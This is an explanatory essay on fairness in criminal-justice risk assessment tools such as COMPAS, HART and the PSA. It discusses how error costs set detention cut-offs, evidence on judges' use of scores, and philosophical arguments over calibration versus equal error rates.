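They tested three requirements. For each one, they fitted the model to 70 percent of the data, measured the results on the rest, and averaged over 100 random splits. "Low-risk" here means that the person would have been released under the single cut-off.

| Requirement | Low-risk people among those detained | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants |
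|---|---|---|
| Equal false-positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of earlier convictions | 10% | 4% |

For every 1,000 defendants, equalising false-positive rates would therefore mean jailing about 42 lower-risk people and releasing 42 higher-risk people in their place. The 7 percent increase amounts to roughly four or five more people rearrested for violence per 1,000 defendants over two years. This estimate combines the study's detention and error rates with violent rearrest rates of 21 percent for Black defendants and 12 percent for white defendants. The study did not estimate the effects of equalising false-negative rates as well.

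Corbett-Davies and Goel later used similar data to argue that equal false-positive rates can hurt both groups. They assumed a correct cut-off of 25 percent, at which society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime. Equalising the rates would move the cut-off to 31 percent for Black defendants and 17 percent for white defendants. (Their text prints these figures in reverse, which contradicts their conclusion that white defendants would face too strict a standard.) Judges would then detain white defendants with a 20 percent risk and release Black defendants with a 30 percent risk, exposing Black communities to more crime.

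The harm to white defendants follows from these assumptions. The harm to Black communities depends on how many of the victims are Black. If only about a third are, a higher cut-off for Black defendants could leave Black people as a group better off, because they would gain all of the additional liberty and suffer only part of the additional crime. Corbett-Davies and Goel make their claim on the condition that most of the harm from the additional crime falls within the community, but the national survey does not support that condition for Black offenders.

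The 7 percent estimate has other weaknesses. It assumes that detention prevents two years of offending, although detention before trial is often much shorter. It also assumes that the number of people in jail stays fixed, so that each higher-risk person released is replaced by a lower-risk one. A county could instead narrow the gap by detaining fewer Black defendants without detaining anyone else in their place, which would mean more crime but also less detention. The paper acknowledges that it counts only immediate effects, and that some detentions do more harm than others, for instance when the defendant is the only carer for her children. It also notes that a county could reduce wrongful detention in both groups by collecting better data, raising the cut-off for everyone or replacing jail with supervision.

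### Is the cost real if arrests are a poor measure?

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that estimates like these overstate the drawbacks of fairness constraints because they judge errors by arrests rather than crimes. If police arrest Black people too readily, a model that predicts arrest will exaggerate their risk of offending. A fairness constraint that makes the model worse at predicting arrest could then make it better at predicting crime.

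Cofone and Khern-am-nuai began by training a common type of regression model to reproduce COMPAS's labels. COMPAS labelled Black people high risk at 2.1 times the rate for everyone else, and the model did so at 2.7 times the rate. They conclude that such models amplify the bias in their data. But a model that gives each person the likelier of two labels tends to exaggerate differences between groups, whether or not those differences reflect bias. If 60 percent of people under 25 and 40 percent of older people had the high-risk label, a model that used only age would give it to all of the younger people and none of the older ones.

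They then searched for models that nearly satisfied a fairness constraint and compared the models' labels with ProPublica's records of who was rearrested, using data corrected for the error Barenstein found. The table gives their equalized odds results for 621 Black people and 623 others. In their tables, they call a rearrested person with a low-risk label a "false positive", the reverse of the usual meaning in this debate, so the terms are switched here.

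| | Black, no constraint | Black, with constraint | Others, no constraint | Others, with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk labels | 296 | 156 | 135 | 63 |
| False positives | 96 | 27 | 45 | 12 |
| False negatives | 62 | 133 | 89 | 128 |
| Correct labels | 463 | 461 | 489 | 483 |
| False-positive rate | 27% | 8% | 10% | 3% |
| False-negative rate | 24% | 51% | 50% | 72% |

The constrained model assigns only about half as many higher-risk labels. It wrongly labels 102 fewer people as higher-risk, but it misses 110 more people who were rearrested. The number of correct labels therefore hardly changes, which seems to support the claim that fairness can require little loss of accuracy. It also fits an argument by Emily Black and colleagues, whom Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite, that a task almost always has several equally accurate models, some of which produce smaller disparities.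 But a count of correct labels weighs the two errors equally, and whether this is a good exchange depends on how one weighs them. The groups' error rates also still differ noticeably despite the constraint.

The results for demographic parity, which requires equal shares of low-risk labels between groups, are harder to interpret as a success. That model treated the groups alike by labelling almost everyone low risk (607 of the 621 Black people and 614 of the 623 others). It missed 421 of the 441 people who were rearrested.

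Neither result contradicts the 2017 estimate, because the two studies examined different policies. Corbett-Davies and colleagues changed which people were detained but not how many, whereas Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's constrained models labelled far fewer people higher-risk. The studies also measured different outcomes, since the 2017 study counted only rearrests for violent offences, while Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's counts are so high that they must include rearrests for any offence.

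The case against the 2017 estimate therefore rests on the argument about mismeasurement, and the article has no data on actual offending to test it. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai accept that a constraint could "overcorrect or undercorrect", but they argue that it does not reduce safety if it corrects by no more than the bias in arrests.

Part of that bias consists of offences by white people that police never discover. Those offences do not make the rearrested Black defendants any less dangerous, so they are a poor reason to think that releasing more of these defendants would do no harm. The undiscovered offences matter more when a jail has a fixed number of places, as in the 2017 study. A court that underestimates white defendants' risk will then jail some Black defendants who are less dangerous than white defendants it releases, and separate cut-offs could correct the mistake.

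The cut-offs of 31 percent measured risk for Black defendants and 17 percent for white defendants would apply the same true standard if defendants at the two cut-offs were equally likely to commit a new violent offence. For that to be the case, police would have to be about 1.8 times as likely to arrest a Black defendant who commits such an offence as a white defendant who does. A smaller bias in arrests would remove only part of the harm from using different cut-offs.

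Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite criminologists' estimate that police are on average more than twice as likely to arrest Black people as white people for an offence, which would be enough. They also believe that the disparity extends to violent crime. But Corbett-Davies and Goel cite research finding that the racial make-up of people arrested for violent offences is in line with what victims report and with what people say about their own offending. If that research is right, mismeasured arrests could explain away much of the apparent loss from constraining a tool that predicts drug arrests, but little of the 7 percent.

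## How do decision-makers weigh the two errors?

When Corbett-Davies and Goel assumed a correct cut-off of 25 percent, they judged how bad it is to detain someone needlessly compared with releasing someone who then commits a crime. Every other cut-off implies such a judgement, even if the official who chose it never thought about the comparison.

### From costs to a cut-off

Suppose a judge must detain or release a defendant who has a risk p of reoffending. Let C(FP) be the cost of a false positive and C(FN) the cost of a false negative, and assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing. If the judge detains the defendant, there is a chance of 1 − p that the detention is needless, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C(FP). If the judge releases him, the expected cost is p × C(FN). Detention has the lower expected cost when:

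p × C(FN) > (1 − p) × C(FP)

Solving for p gives the rule:

p > C(FP) / (C(FP) + C(FN))

The right-hand side is the cut-off. It depends only on how many times worse one error is than the other, so nobody needs to put an absolute value on either.

| Judgement | Calculation | Detain above |
|---|---|---|
| A needless detention is ten times worse | 10 / (10 + 1) | 91% |
| Both errors are equally bad | 1 / (1 + 1) | 50% |
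| A missed offender is three times worse | 1 / (1 + 3) | 25% |
| A missed offender is ten times worse | 1 / (1 + 10) | 9% |

In group A, half of the 100 people have a 70 percent risk of reoffending and half have a 30 percent risk. A judge who thinks detaining someone needlessly is ten times worse than releasing someone who reoffends would release everyone and make 50 false negatives. A judge with the opposite view would detain everyone and make 50 false positives. Both judges have the same accurate scores, and each acts sensibly by his own standard.

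However, correct decisions usually cause some harm too. A defendant who would have reoffended still spends weeks in jail. If that harm counts in full, C(FN) should be the harm of the crime minus the harm of the detention that would have prevented it. With the values from the earlier community account, 1 unit of harm for a detention and 4 for a crime, C(FN) is 3 and the cut-off is again 25 percent, or 1/(1 + 3). If jailing a person who would have reoffended counted as harmless, the cut-off would be 20 percent, or 1/(1 + 4).

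The risk estimate also has to match the decision. A judge considering a month in jail needs to know the chance of an offence during that month, because the detention cannot prevent later offences. ProPublica's rearrest rates cover two years and include minor offences, so they are far too high for this purpose.

### Where Blackstone's ratio stops applying

The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone gave the best-known view on weighing errors in criminal law: "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". *Benefits of Error in Criminal Justice*, a note in the Virginia Law Review, points out that nobody insists on exactly ten, and that lawyers quote the line to express a general preference for wrongful acquittals over wrongful convictions. If we take the ratio literally and treat one wrongful conviction as being as bad as ten wrongful acquittals, a court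 should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 91 percent.

The principle has critics even in criminal law. According to *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015), it became prominent partly because death was once the only penalty for many crimes. Its defenders now argue that a false conviction does more harm than a false acquittal. The article objects that this argument looks at one case at a time and ignores how the principle changes the whole system. It argues that, with those effects included, the principle helps innocent defendants less than people assume and may even harm them.

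A 91 percent cut-off for detention before trial would release almost everyone, since even among Broward defendants with the high label, only about three-quarters were rearrested for anything within two years. But the analogy with conviction is poor, because a defendant in a bail hearing has not yet done what the score predicts. A judge who releases a man who robs a shop the following week has not let a guilty man escape in the way a court does when it acquits a robber, because the robbery had not happened at the time of the hearing.

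Stevenson and Mayson note in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* that the state may punish people only for a past wrongful act, which rules out preventive detention as punishment. US courts allow it as regulation instead. Most people think a guilty person deserves prison, so when courts punish, only the mistakes count as costs. A defendant cannot deserve jail for an offence he has not yet committed, so his detention is a cost even when the forecast was right. Blackstone's ratio compares only mistakes, so in this respect it understates the case against detention.

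Other differences favour a lower cut-off. A mistaken release results in a new victim, while a false acquittal leaves an old crime unpunished. Detention before trial is also usually much shorter than a prison sentence. The number ten therefore cannot simply carry over from trials to bail hearings.

### Philadelphia: from ten to one to 2.6 to one

Philadelphia's probation and parole department reversed Blackstone's ratio, treating false negatives as worse than false positives. In 2005 it asked the University of Pennsylvania to forecast which of the roughly 50,000 people under its supervision would commit murder. A typical officer was responsible for 150 to 200 people. *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees* (Berk, Sherman and colleagues, 2009) reports that only 322 of the 30,000 cases used to build the forecast led to a charge of murder or attempted murder within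 two years. A forecast that nobody would be charged would have been right about 99 percent of the time, but all its errors would have been false negatives.

The researchers asked officials how bad each error would be. The officials thought missing a future killer would be very serious. They were not especially worried about false positives, which would mainly mean closer supervision and more services for someone who might well commit other serious crimes. When the researchers pressed them for a number, they broadly agreed that a false negative was about ten times as bad as a false positive.

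By the formula, that ratio justifies special supervision for anyone with a risk above 9 percent. Such a low cut-off would be alarming if the consequence were prison. Berk and colleagues state that the department wanted the forecasts only to allocate scarce resources, not to decide who should go back to prison.

The department never used these murder forecasts on incoming cases. Barnes and Hyatt (2012), in *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending*, describe the tool that it did use, from 2009. This sorted people into high, moderate and low risk, where high meant a forecast of at least one serious offence, such as murder, robbery or a sexual crime, within two years. The leaders again started with a ratio of ten to one. The resulting model put far more people in the high-risk group than the department could supervise, since it had enough staff to treat only about 15 percent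 of its cases that way. After several attempts, they settled on a model with these results:

| | Serious offence | No serious offence |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast high risk | 7,112 | 11,700 |
| Forecast moderate or low risk | 4,468 | 96,655 |

There are 2.6 false positives for each false negative, and Barnes and Hyatt conclude that the department considered a false negative about 2.6 times as costly. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, also define a cost ratio as the number of one kind of error divided by the number of the other. But this is an error ratio, and it need not equal the ratio of costs. In group A, every cut-off between 30 and 70 percent produces 15 false positives and 15 false negatives. The equal counts are compatible with thinking a missed offender 2.3 times as bad as a needless detention, or with thinking the reverse. (Whether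 different error ratios for two groups show unequal concern for them is a separate question.)

Philadelphia's 2.6 therefore shows the mix of errors the leaders accepted with the staff they had. With twice as many officers, they might have accepted more false positives without changing their minds about how bad each error was.

Geoffrey Barnes, one of the tool's designers, insisted that the agency should choose how to balance the errors. He told the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Department of Justice, that this "is not the job of the team's statisticians", because the agency's leaders have to live with the consequences. That is a good reason not to let statisticians decide alone, but a weaker one for letting the leaders decide alone, since probationers and victims also live with the consequences.

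### Durham: cautious and dangerous errors

Barnes later helped Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, build the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART). Custody officers were to use it after an arrest, when deciding whether to release, prosecute or divert a suspect. HART's forecast is high if it predicts a serious offence within two years, moderate if it predicts only lesser offences, and low if it predicts none. Urwin's thesis, *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers* (2016), tested the tool on 14,882 custody events from 2013. Urwin worked for the force and Barnes supervised the thesis, so this was not an outside evaluation.

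| Share of all custody events | Serious offence | Lesser offence only | No offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast high | 6.3% | 10.0% | 2.2% |
| Forecast moderate | 4.9% | 32.5% | 13.6% |
| Forecast low | 0.7% | 5.8% | 24.0% |

Urwin calls an error "cautious" if the forecast was too high and "dangerous" if it was too low. A high forecast for someone who commits no offence is "very cautious", and a low forecast for someone who commits a serious offence is "very dangerous". There were 332 very cautious errors and 108 very dangerous ones, a ratio of about three to one. The ratio was closer to two to one in the data Barnes had used to build the model, and nobody had decided to change it. Urwin suggests that offending in 2013 differed from that in earlier years, with recorded violence and sexual offences rising.

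The police force chose the model's cost ratios. In the University of Cambridge article *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence*, Urwin explains that the worst error would be a low forecast for someone who "turned out high". The article describes HART as 98 percent accurate at avoiding this error, but that figure depends on the denominator. The 108 errors of this kind are 2.4 percent of the people with a low forecast and 6 percent of the 1,765 people who went on to a serious offence. Of those 1,765 people, 47 percent had a low or moderate forecast.

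Some of the dangerous errors may not have been errors. Urwin examined three of the 108. Two involved arrests for sexual offences in which the police took no further action, and in the third a court found the suspect not guilty. HART's records listed all three as serious offenders whom the model had missed.

The names of the errors also reflect the point of view of the police. In *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*, Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018) explain that a moderate forecast made a suspect eligible for Checkpoint, a programme that deals with offences outside court and tries to prevent further ones. About 1,490 of the 2013 cases had a high forecast but only a lesser offence afterwards. If HART had been in use that year, those suspects could have lost the chance to avoid prosecution because of an error called "cautious".

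Oswald and colleagues, including Urwin and Barnes, advise police forces to justify the percentages of both errors and any precautionary approach to false negatives. They also report that officers who made their own forecasts agreed with HART only 55.5 percent of the time. These officers avoided the extremes and chose moderate risk in 61 percent of cases. Police Professional's *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* reports that Durham stopped using HART in September 2020 because keeping the model up to date and within legal and ethical requirements took too many resources.

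### What people say the errors cost

The officials in Philadelphia and Durham gave their own opinions of how bad each error was. Stevenson and Mayson instead asked members of the public to imagine themselves as both the detained person and the victim. One of their questions was how much time in jail would be as bad as being burgled. The median answers were:

| Crime | Equally bad time in jail |
|---|---|
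| Burglary | 1 day |
| Robbery | 3 days |
| Aggravated assault | 1 month |

The answers differed little by race, gender or social class. People who had been in jail or had been victims of crime gave similar answers to everyone else, which makes it less likely that respondents were misjudging an unfamiliar experience.

Stevenson and Mayson ask whether it would be worth jailing ten people for 30 days each to prevent one armed robbery. By the median answers, a month in jail does as much harm as an aggravated assault, so the answer is clearly no. Detaining someone for a month is worthwhile only if it is practically certain to prevent something as bad as an aggravated assault.

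No risk score can identify people that dangerous. Stevenson and Mayson cite a validation study of COMPAS in which even defendants in the highest risk group had only a 2.5 percent chance of arrest for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to detain 40 of them for a month to prevent one such arrest. If the offence was an aggravated assault, the detentions would do 40 times as much harm as they prevented. A judge who still favours detention must value a month of a defendant's life at no more than a fortieth of what the median respondent did. Stevenson and Mayson suspect that officials discount defendants' welfare in this way, usually without admitting it. They think the law forbids such discounting because a defendant awaiting trial is presumed innocent.

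The gap is too large for moderate errors in the survey to close, but the comparison is incomplete. Arrests miss many offences, so the true risk is higher than 2.5 percent. The table omits murder, which judges probably fear most. The survey also leaves out the fear that crime causes in a neighbourhood and the money that jails cost. Stevenson and Mayson expect such effects to fall on both sides of the comparison and change the result little. Some people will reject the whole calculation because they think the state may never jail a responsible adult for something he has not done.

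People seem much less protective of defendants when asked about trials. *Error Aversions and Due Process* (Garrett and Mitchell, 2023) used national surveys of more than 12,000 people and found that most Americans consider false convictions and false acquittals equally bad, while a sizeable minority think false acquittals are worse. By the formula, weighing the two errors equally would allow a court to convict whenever guilt was more likely than not, a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. By contrast, the US Supreme Court has often quoted Blackstone, according to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Beyond Protecting the Innocent*.

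The two surveys are compatible. Garrett and Mitchell asked about mistakes by courts, which most respondents will picture happening to somebody else, while Stevenson and Mayson asked people to imagine being jailed themselves. A person can think both mistakes equally serious for a court and still prefer being burgled to spending a night in jail. But the contrast suggests that the relative weight survey respondents give the two errors depends heavily on whether they imagine they could be the defendant.

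### The error that a judge can see

Judges get plenty of feedback about false negatives and almost none about false positives. If a judge releases a man who then attacks someone, there is a victim, an arrest and perhaps a newspaper story that names the judge. If the judge detains a man who would have stayed out of trouble, the man cannot prove it, and the judge never learns that the detention was needless.

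Berk and colleagues trace some of this caution to the 1988 US presidential election, when Willie Horton, a prisoner who had committed rape while on weekend leave, became a national issue. They report that judges and parole boards have been extremely sensitive to such crimes ever since. They also warn of a vicious circle in which each notorious false negative leads to more prison sentences for people who pose little risk.

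The formula shows how fear of blame can change a decision. Suppose a judge thinks that a needless detention and a missed offence each do the public 1 unit of harm, so the cut-off should be 50 percent. If blame for a missed offence would do the judge another 4 units of harm, the cut-off that suits the judge is 1/(1 + 5), or 17 percent. To avoid blame, the judge then jails everyone whose risk is between 17 and 50 percent.

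Elections offer some evidence that judges respond to this pressure. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied bail judges in competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants, but they returned to their usual practice shortly afterwards. Misconduct by released defendants barely changed, so the additional detentions seem to have done little for public safety.

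A recommendation can also push judges toward leniency. Kentucky's bail judges already saw risk scores before June 2011. After that, they also received a recommendation to be lenient, but only for defendants who scored below a cutoff, according to Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023). In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used that cutoff to separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the score. The recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases.

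The judges had learned nothing new about the defendants' risk. According to Albright, one explanation that fits the results is that a recommendation reduces the blame judges face for mistakes, because they can point to the algorithm if a released defendant commits a crime. In the example above, if the recommendation halved the blame from 4 units to 2, the judge's cut-off would rise from 17 to 25 percent. The judge would then release a defendant with a 20 percent risk instead of jailing them.

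This protection may not apply equally to everyone, since Albright found in earlier work that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants. Judges may have expected more blame if those defendants offended, or they may have trusted the score less.

### Do judges improve on the score?

A judge may have good reasons to override a risk score, since the formula may not include facts such as the defendant's new job, sick child or threat against a witness. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang used data on bail decisions in one US city to test whether overrides make use of such knowledge. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm would have done when they overrode it, and most made overrides no better than random. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

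Weighing the two errors differently could explain why a judge detains more or fewer people than the algorithm recommends, but it cannot explain random choices. However a judge weighs the errors, one who wants to detain ten more people should pick the ten most dangerous of those left, because this prevents more crime and causes fewer needless detentions than picking ten at random.

Judges' decisions also produce unequal error rates. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2022), David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull examined release decisions in New York City. Like the study of Philadelphia and Miami, theirs used the near-random assignment of cases to judges. This let them estimate how many defendants of each race would offend or miss court if released, and then compare white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

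About two-thirds of the gap in release rates remained. This is a comparison of error rates, as in the COMPAS dispute, because the share of harmless defendants whom judges detain is a false-positive rate. The economists found evidence that judges were biased against Black defendants and also used race to predict risk. A county that stopped using its risk score because of unequal error rates could therefore find that its judges' error rates were unequal too.

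### The trial in Dane County

To find out how a score affects judges' decisions, researchers need to compare similar cases in which judges do and do not see it. Kosuke Imai and co-authors did this in a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). Judges received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in some cases and not in others, essentially at random. The PSA uses age and criminal history, but not race or gender, to rate the risk that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A further set of rules turns the three ratings into a recommendation. In Dane County the choice was between cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to go free, and a signature bond, which requires no deposit.

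Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. The following shares come from their counts:

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended cash bail | 36% | 35% |
| Judge required cash bail | 25% | 26% |
| Judge agreed with the PSA | 70% | 76% |

Seeing the recommendation made the judge somewhat more likely to follow it, but cash bail was about as common as before.

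It is harder to tell whether the decisions got better, because nobody can observe how a person on cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues found a way to measure the change in false positives without counting them. Suppose that 75 in every 100 arrested people would behave well on a signature bond. Random assignment makes this share about the same with and without the PSA. If 60 of them get a signature bond when the judge has no score and 58 when the judge has one, then the PSA added two needless cash bails per 100 cases. The 75 cancels out, so the calculation works without knowing it.

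By this method, the PSA did not significantly change the judge's false positives, false negatives or total errors. The result held for white and non-white defendants and for men and women.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked what would have happened if the county had followed the PSA automatically. The trial didn't test this, so they could only calculate upper and lower limits for the number of errors. But the PSA alone would clearly have produced more needless cash bail than the judge, and the difference was particularly large for non-white defendants.

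Whether the judge is better overall depends on how bad a needless cash bail is compared with a missed court date or a new violent crime. For missed court dates, the data favour the judge if a needless cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date, a cut-off of 62 percent. For new violent crime, they favour the judge if it is at least 0.35 times as bad as the crime, a cut-off of 26 percent. Below these ratios, the evidence is inconclusive. It did not favour the PSA alone at any ratio from 0.01 to 100.

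People with quite different values could therefore agree on this county. Philadelphia reported that, for its own errors, a missed violent crime was 2.6 times as bad as a needless cash bail. Someone who accepts that ratio should prefer the judge, since 1/2.6 is 0.38. These data don't show what someone should prefer if they think a missed violent crime is ten times as bad.

This seems to conflict with the finding that most judges do worse than an algorithm when they override it, but the two studies tested different tools and counted errors differently. According to Ben-Michael and colleagues, Angelova and her co-authors looked at misconduct among released defendants, a measure that leaves out needless detention. The PSA's main fault in Dane County was recommending cash bail too often.

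The trial has other limits. Its results are interim and cover about 40 percent of its cases. Cash bail is not the same as detention, because some people pay it, and some people with a signature bond stay in jail for other reasons. The method also counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would have offended on a signature bond, even someone who would have paid the bail and offended anyway. Imai and colleagues had earlier treated such people as a separate group, which requires stronger assumptions.

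The result might also differ with other judges. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate judges with various biases in responding to a score, and examines how much those biases shift the trial's estimated effect. Judges who always defer to the PSA would impose many of the needless cash bails it recommends, while the PSA would have no effect on judges who ignore it.

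A newer trial of the PSA took place in four Utah counties, where judges make the first release decision from written files, without seeing the defendant. *Triage Score* (2026) reports that the researchers obtained the police affidavits and other materials that the judges had read. They can therefore check whether a judge's reason for overriding the score was in the file. This may not be possible with a live hearing, because the judge may be reacting to something that no record contains.

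## Does fairness require equal error rates?

Neither COMPAS nor the bail judges in New York City had equal error rates, but people disagree about whether such a gap is unfair in itself. ProPublica took it as a sign of bias. Several philosophers deny that it is one, arguing mostly from small invented cases in which the arithmetic is simple and the people have no history. Their critics doubt that we can learn much about real defendants from such cases.

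### Coins in two rooms

Suppose organisers give each person in a building a random coin labelled with its chance of landing heads, then randomly assign the people to two rooms. A predictor uses the labelled chance as each person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 50 percent. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that this predictor is perfectly fair because it ignores the rooms and uses the one relevant fact, and no other method could be expected to do as well.

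In room A, 12 people have coins with a 75 percent chance of heads and 8 have coins with a 12.5 percent chance. In room B, 10 people have coins with a 60 percent chance and 10 have coins with a 40 percent chance. If the coins land heads at exactly their labeled rates, half the people in each room get heads. The table lists ten measures that, according to various proposals, a fair predictor should make equal across groups.

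| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 69% | 52% |
| Average score of people who get tails | 31% | 48% |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False-negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Share of heads predictions that are right | 75% | 60% |
| Share of tails predictions that are right | 88% | 60% |
| False-positive rate divided by false-negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
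| Share of people predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| Heads predictions divided by actual heads | 1.2 | 1.0 |

All ten measures differ between the rooms. The predictor fails equalized odds, which is close to ProPublica's standard, and predictive parity, which Northpointe defended. It satisfies only calibration, since 75 percent of the people with a score of 75 percent get heads, and likewise for the other scores. The error rates differ even though both rooms have the same base rate, because the coins in room B are closer to 50–50 and therefore harder to predict.

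If the predictor is perfectly fair, then none of the ten standards it fails is necessary for fairness. Hedden argues that one could attach rewards to the predictions without wronging anybody because of their room, in reply to the objection that predictions about coins cannot be unfair because nothing depends on them. He also extends the case to people. If a score gives each person's true chance of, say, reoffending, and the people are sorted into two rooms at random, the error rates may again differ between the rooms. Some people may have a high risk because of past injustice, but the score is not unfair to anyone because of their room.

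The case provides much less support for calibration. No score occurs in both rooms, so the case doesn't test whether the same score means the same thing in each. Hedden says that calibration is the only standard the case does not rule out. He argues for it separately, on the grounds that relying on a score that indicated different risks in two groups would seem to mean treating people differently because of their group. He thinks calibration is probably not enough to make a predictor fair.

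### What the rooms leave out

Hedden grants that rooms are unlike races, since nobody has been oppressed for being in room B, and being there does not affect how a coin lands. He replies that a single counterexample refutes a claim about what fairness always requires. This is correct, but fairness might still require some kind of equality between groups when one of them has suffered injustice.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lazar and Stone consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group than for an advantaged one and its makers could improve it without making predictions for the advantaged group unreasonably worse. When the difference results from past injustice, people who use the model help keep that injustice going.

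A change to the coin case supports this view. Suppose room B has 10 two-headed coins and 10 two-tailed coins, and the predictor uses the colour of a sticker on each coin instead of reading its label. Six of the 10 coins with red stickers are two-headed, as are 4 of the 10 with blue stickers, so the predictor gives them scores of 60 and 40 percent respectively. Every figure for room B stays the same, and the score is still calibrated, but reading the labels would have prevented all eight errors. If the organisers had always neglected the people in room B, those people would have a strong complaint, yet we could not tell their situation from the one Hedden describes by looking at the table.

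Lazar and Stone have a good answer to anyone who concludes from the coin example that differences in accuracy never matter. Their argument gives less support to ProPublica's criticism of COMPAS, because they object to tools that predict worse for one group. COMPAS was about equally accurate for Black and white defendants in Broward County, and unequal false-positive rates do not show that a tool predicts worse for one group.

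Castro argues in *Just Machines* that equal error rates and calibration test only formal fairness, the equal and impartial application of rules, and that impartially applied rules can still be unfair. In one of his examples, a school district tries to hire effective teachers by looking at which of its past teachers raised test scores most. Minority teachers tend to work in schools with many minority pupils, and those schools get less money, which makes their test scores hard to raise. The district therefore learns to favour graduates of colleges with few minority students. The error rates could still look fine if an auditor treated test scores as a true measure of who teaches well.

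### Would anyone rather be in the other group?

In Long's grading example, 40 percent of the papers that deserved an A got a B in Filbert's section, compared with 10 percent in the other section, although 20 percent of the Bs were wrong in both. Long uses the example to argue that a higher false-positive rate gives the members of a group no reason to wish they belonged to the other group. Without such a reason, they cannot complain that the rate makes the procedure unfair to them. If nobody has that complaint, Long concludes, unequal rates alone do not make a procedure unfair.

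To support the first step, Long supposes that the teacher marks the other section more harshly, giving 12 Bs there, of which 3 are wrong. Now 25 percent of the Bs in that section are wrong, compared with 20 percent in Filbert's. The other section still has the lower false-positive rate, at 15 percent compared with 40 percent in Filbert's. Yet Long thinks Filbert should now prefer his own section, where the teacher is more lenient.

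Long contrasts this with an uncalibrated score. Suppose a score of 8 means an 80 percent chance of rearrest for white defendants but only 60 percent for Black defendants, and judges who do not know this detain everyone with an 8. They then needlessly detain 20 percent of the white defendants with that score and 40 percent of the Black defendants with it. The effect is the same as using accurate scores and openly setting a lower cut-off for Black defendants. Long concludes that once a court has chosen suitable cut-offs, fairness requires calibration.

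Whether someone has reason to prefer being in the other group depends on what stays the same when we imagine the switch. A Black defendant with a miscalibrated score of 8 gains nothing if his record and questionnaire answers stay the same, because a tool that ignores race would also give him an 8 as a white man. If his 60 percent risk stays the same, he gets a lower score as a white man and may go free. His complaint therefore depends on keeping his risk the same. Filbert has no complaint on that basis, since a B is equally reliable in both sections. He has reason to switch only if we assume that his paper would still have deserved an A in the other section.

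The argument therefore works only if risk is the right thing to hold constant. Holding risk constant suits a judge, who has to decide without knowing the outcome, better than it suits a county reviewing how its system has distributed harm.

Long also argues that requiring equal false-positive rates would lead to absurd recommendations. To bring the rate in Filbert's section down to 10 percent, the teacher would have to correct three of the four wrong Bs. She does not know which of the 20 Bs are wrong, so she would have to raise about 15 of them to A, and about 12 of those papers would not deserve it. Long thinks fairness gives her no reason, even a weak one, to do this.

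A defender of equal error rates could answer that they matter only when the errors are burdens and fall more often on a group that is already disadvantaged. That would exclude the grading case, but it would concede Long's main point, because the disadvantage would explain the unfairness, which unequal rates alone would not. Long says that in Broward the demand for equal rates happens to support a plausible conclusion, that fewer Black defendants should be detained, but for the wrong reason. He would rather correct directly for biased arrests, and thinks the fairest policy is plausibly to abolish most pretrial detention.

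### The hiring committee

Calibration also has awkward consequences. Researchers who study hiring bias often use audit studies, sending employers identical applications under, for example, male and female names and counting the replies. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen imagines a committee that would pass any such test. It assesses 500 male and 500 female applicants. Because past discrimination kept women from gaining experience, 180 of the men are qualified but only 20 of the women. The committee correctly judges 90 percent of the qualified applicants and 90 percent of the unqualified applicants of each sex.

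| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants the committee passes | 162 | 18 |
| Unqualified applicants the committee passes | 32 | 48 |
| Share of those it passes who are qualified | 84% | 27% |
| Share of unqualified applicants it passes | 10% | 10% |
| Share of qualified applicants it rejects | 10% | 10% |

The committee meets equalized odds exactly but is far from calibrated, because its approval is much weaker evidence about a woman than about a man. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks many people would still see no unfair bias against men. If they are right, and hiring and sentencing are alike in this respect, a lack of calibration is not in itself unfair in sentencing either.

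To support the judgement about hiring, he supposes that the committee starts giving men extra points for being men. It might now pass 95 percent of the qualified men and 15 percent of the unqualified ones. Of the men it passed, 78 percent would be qualified, still far more than the 27 percent of the women it passed. If a lack of calibration were unfair to men, they could complain of bias against them under a procedure that openly favours them.

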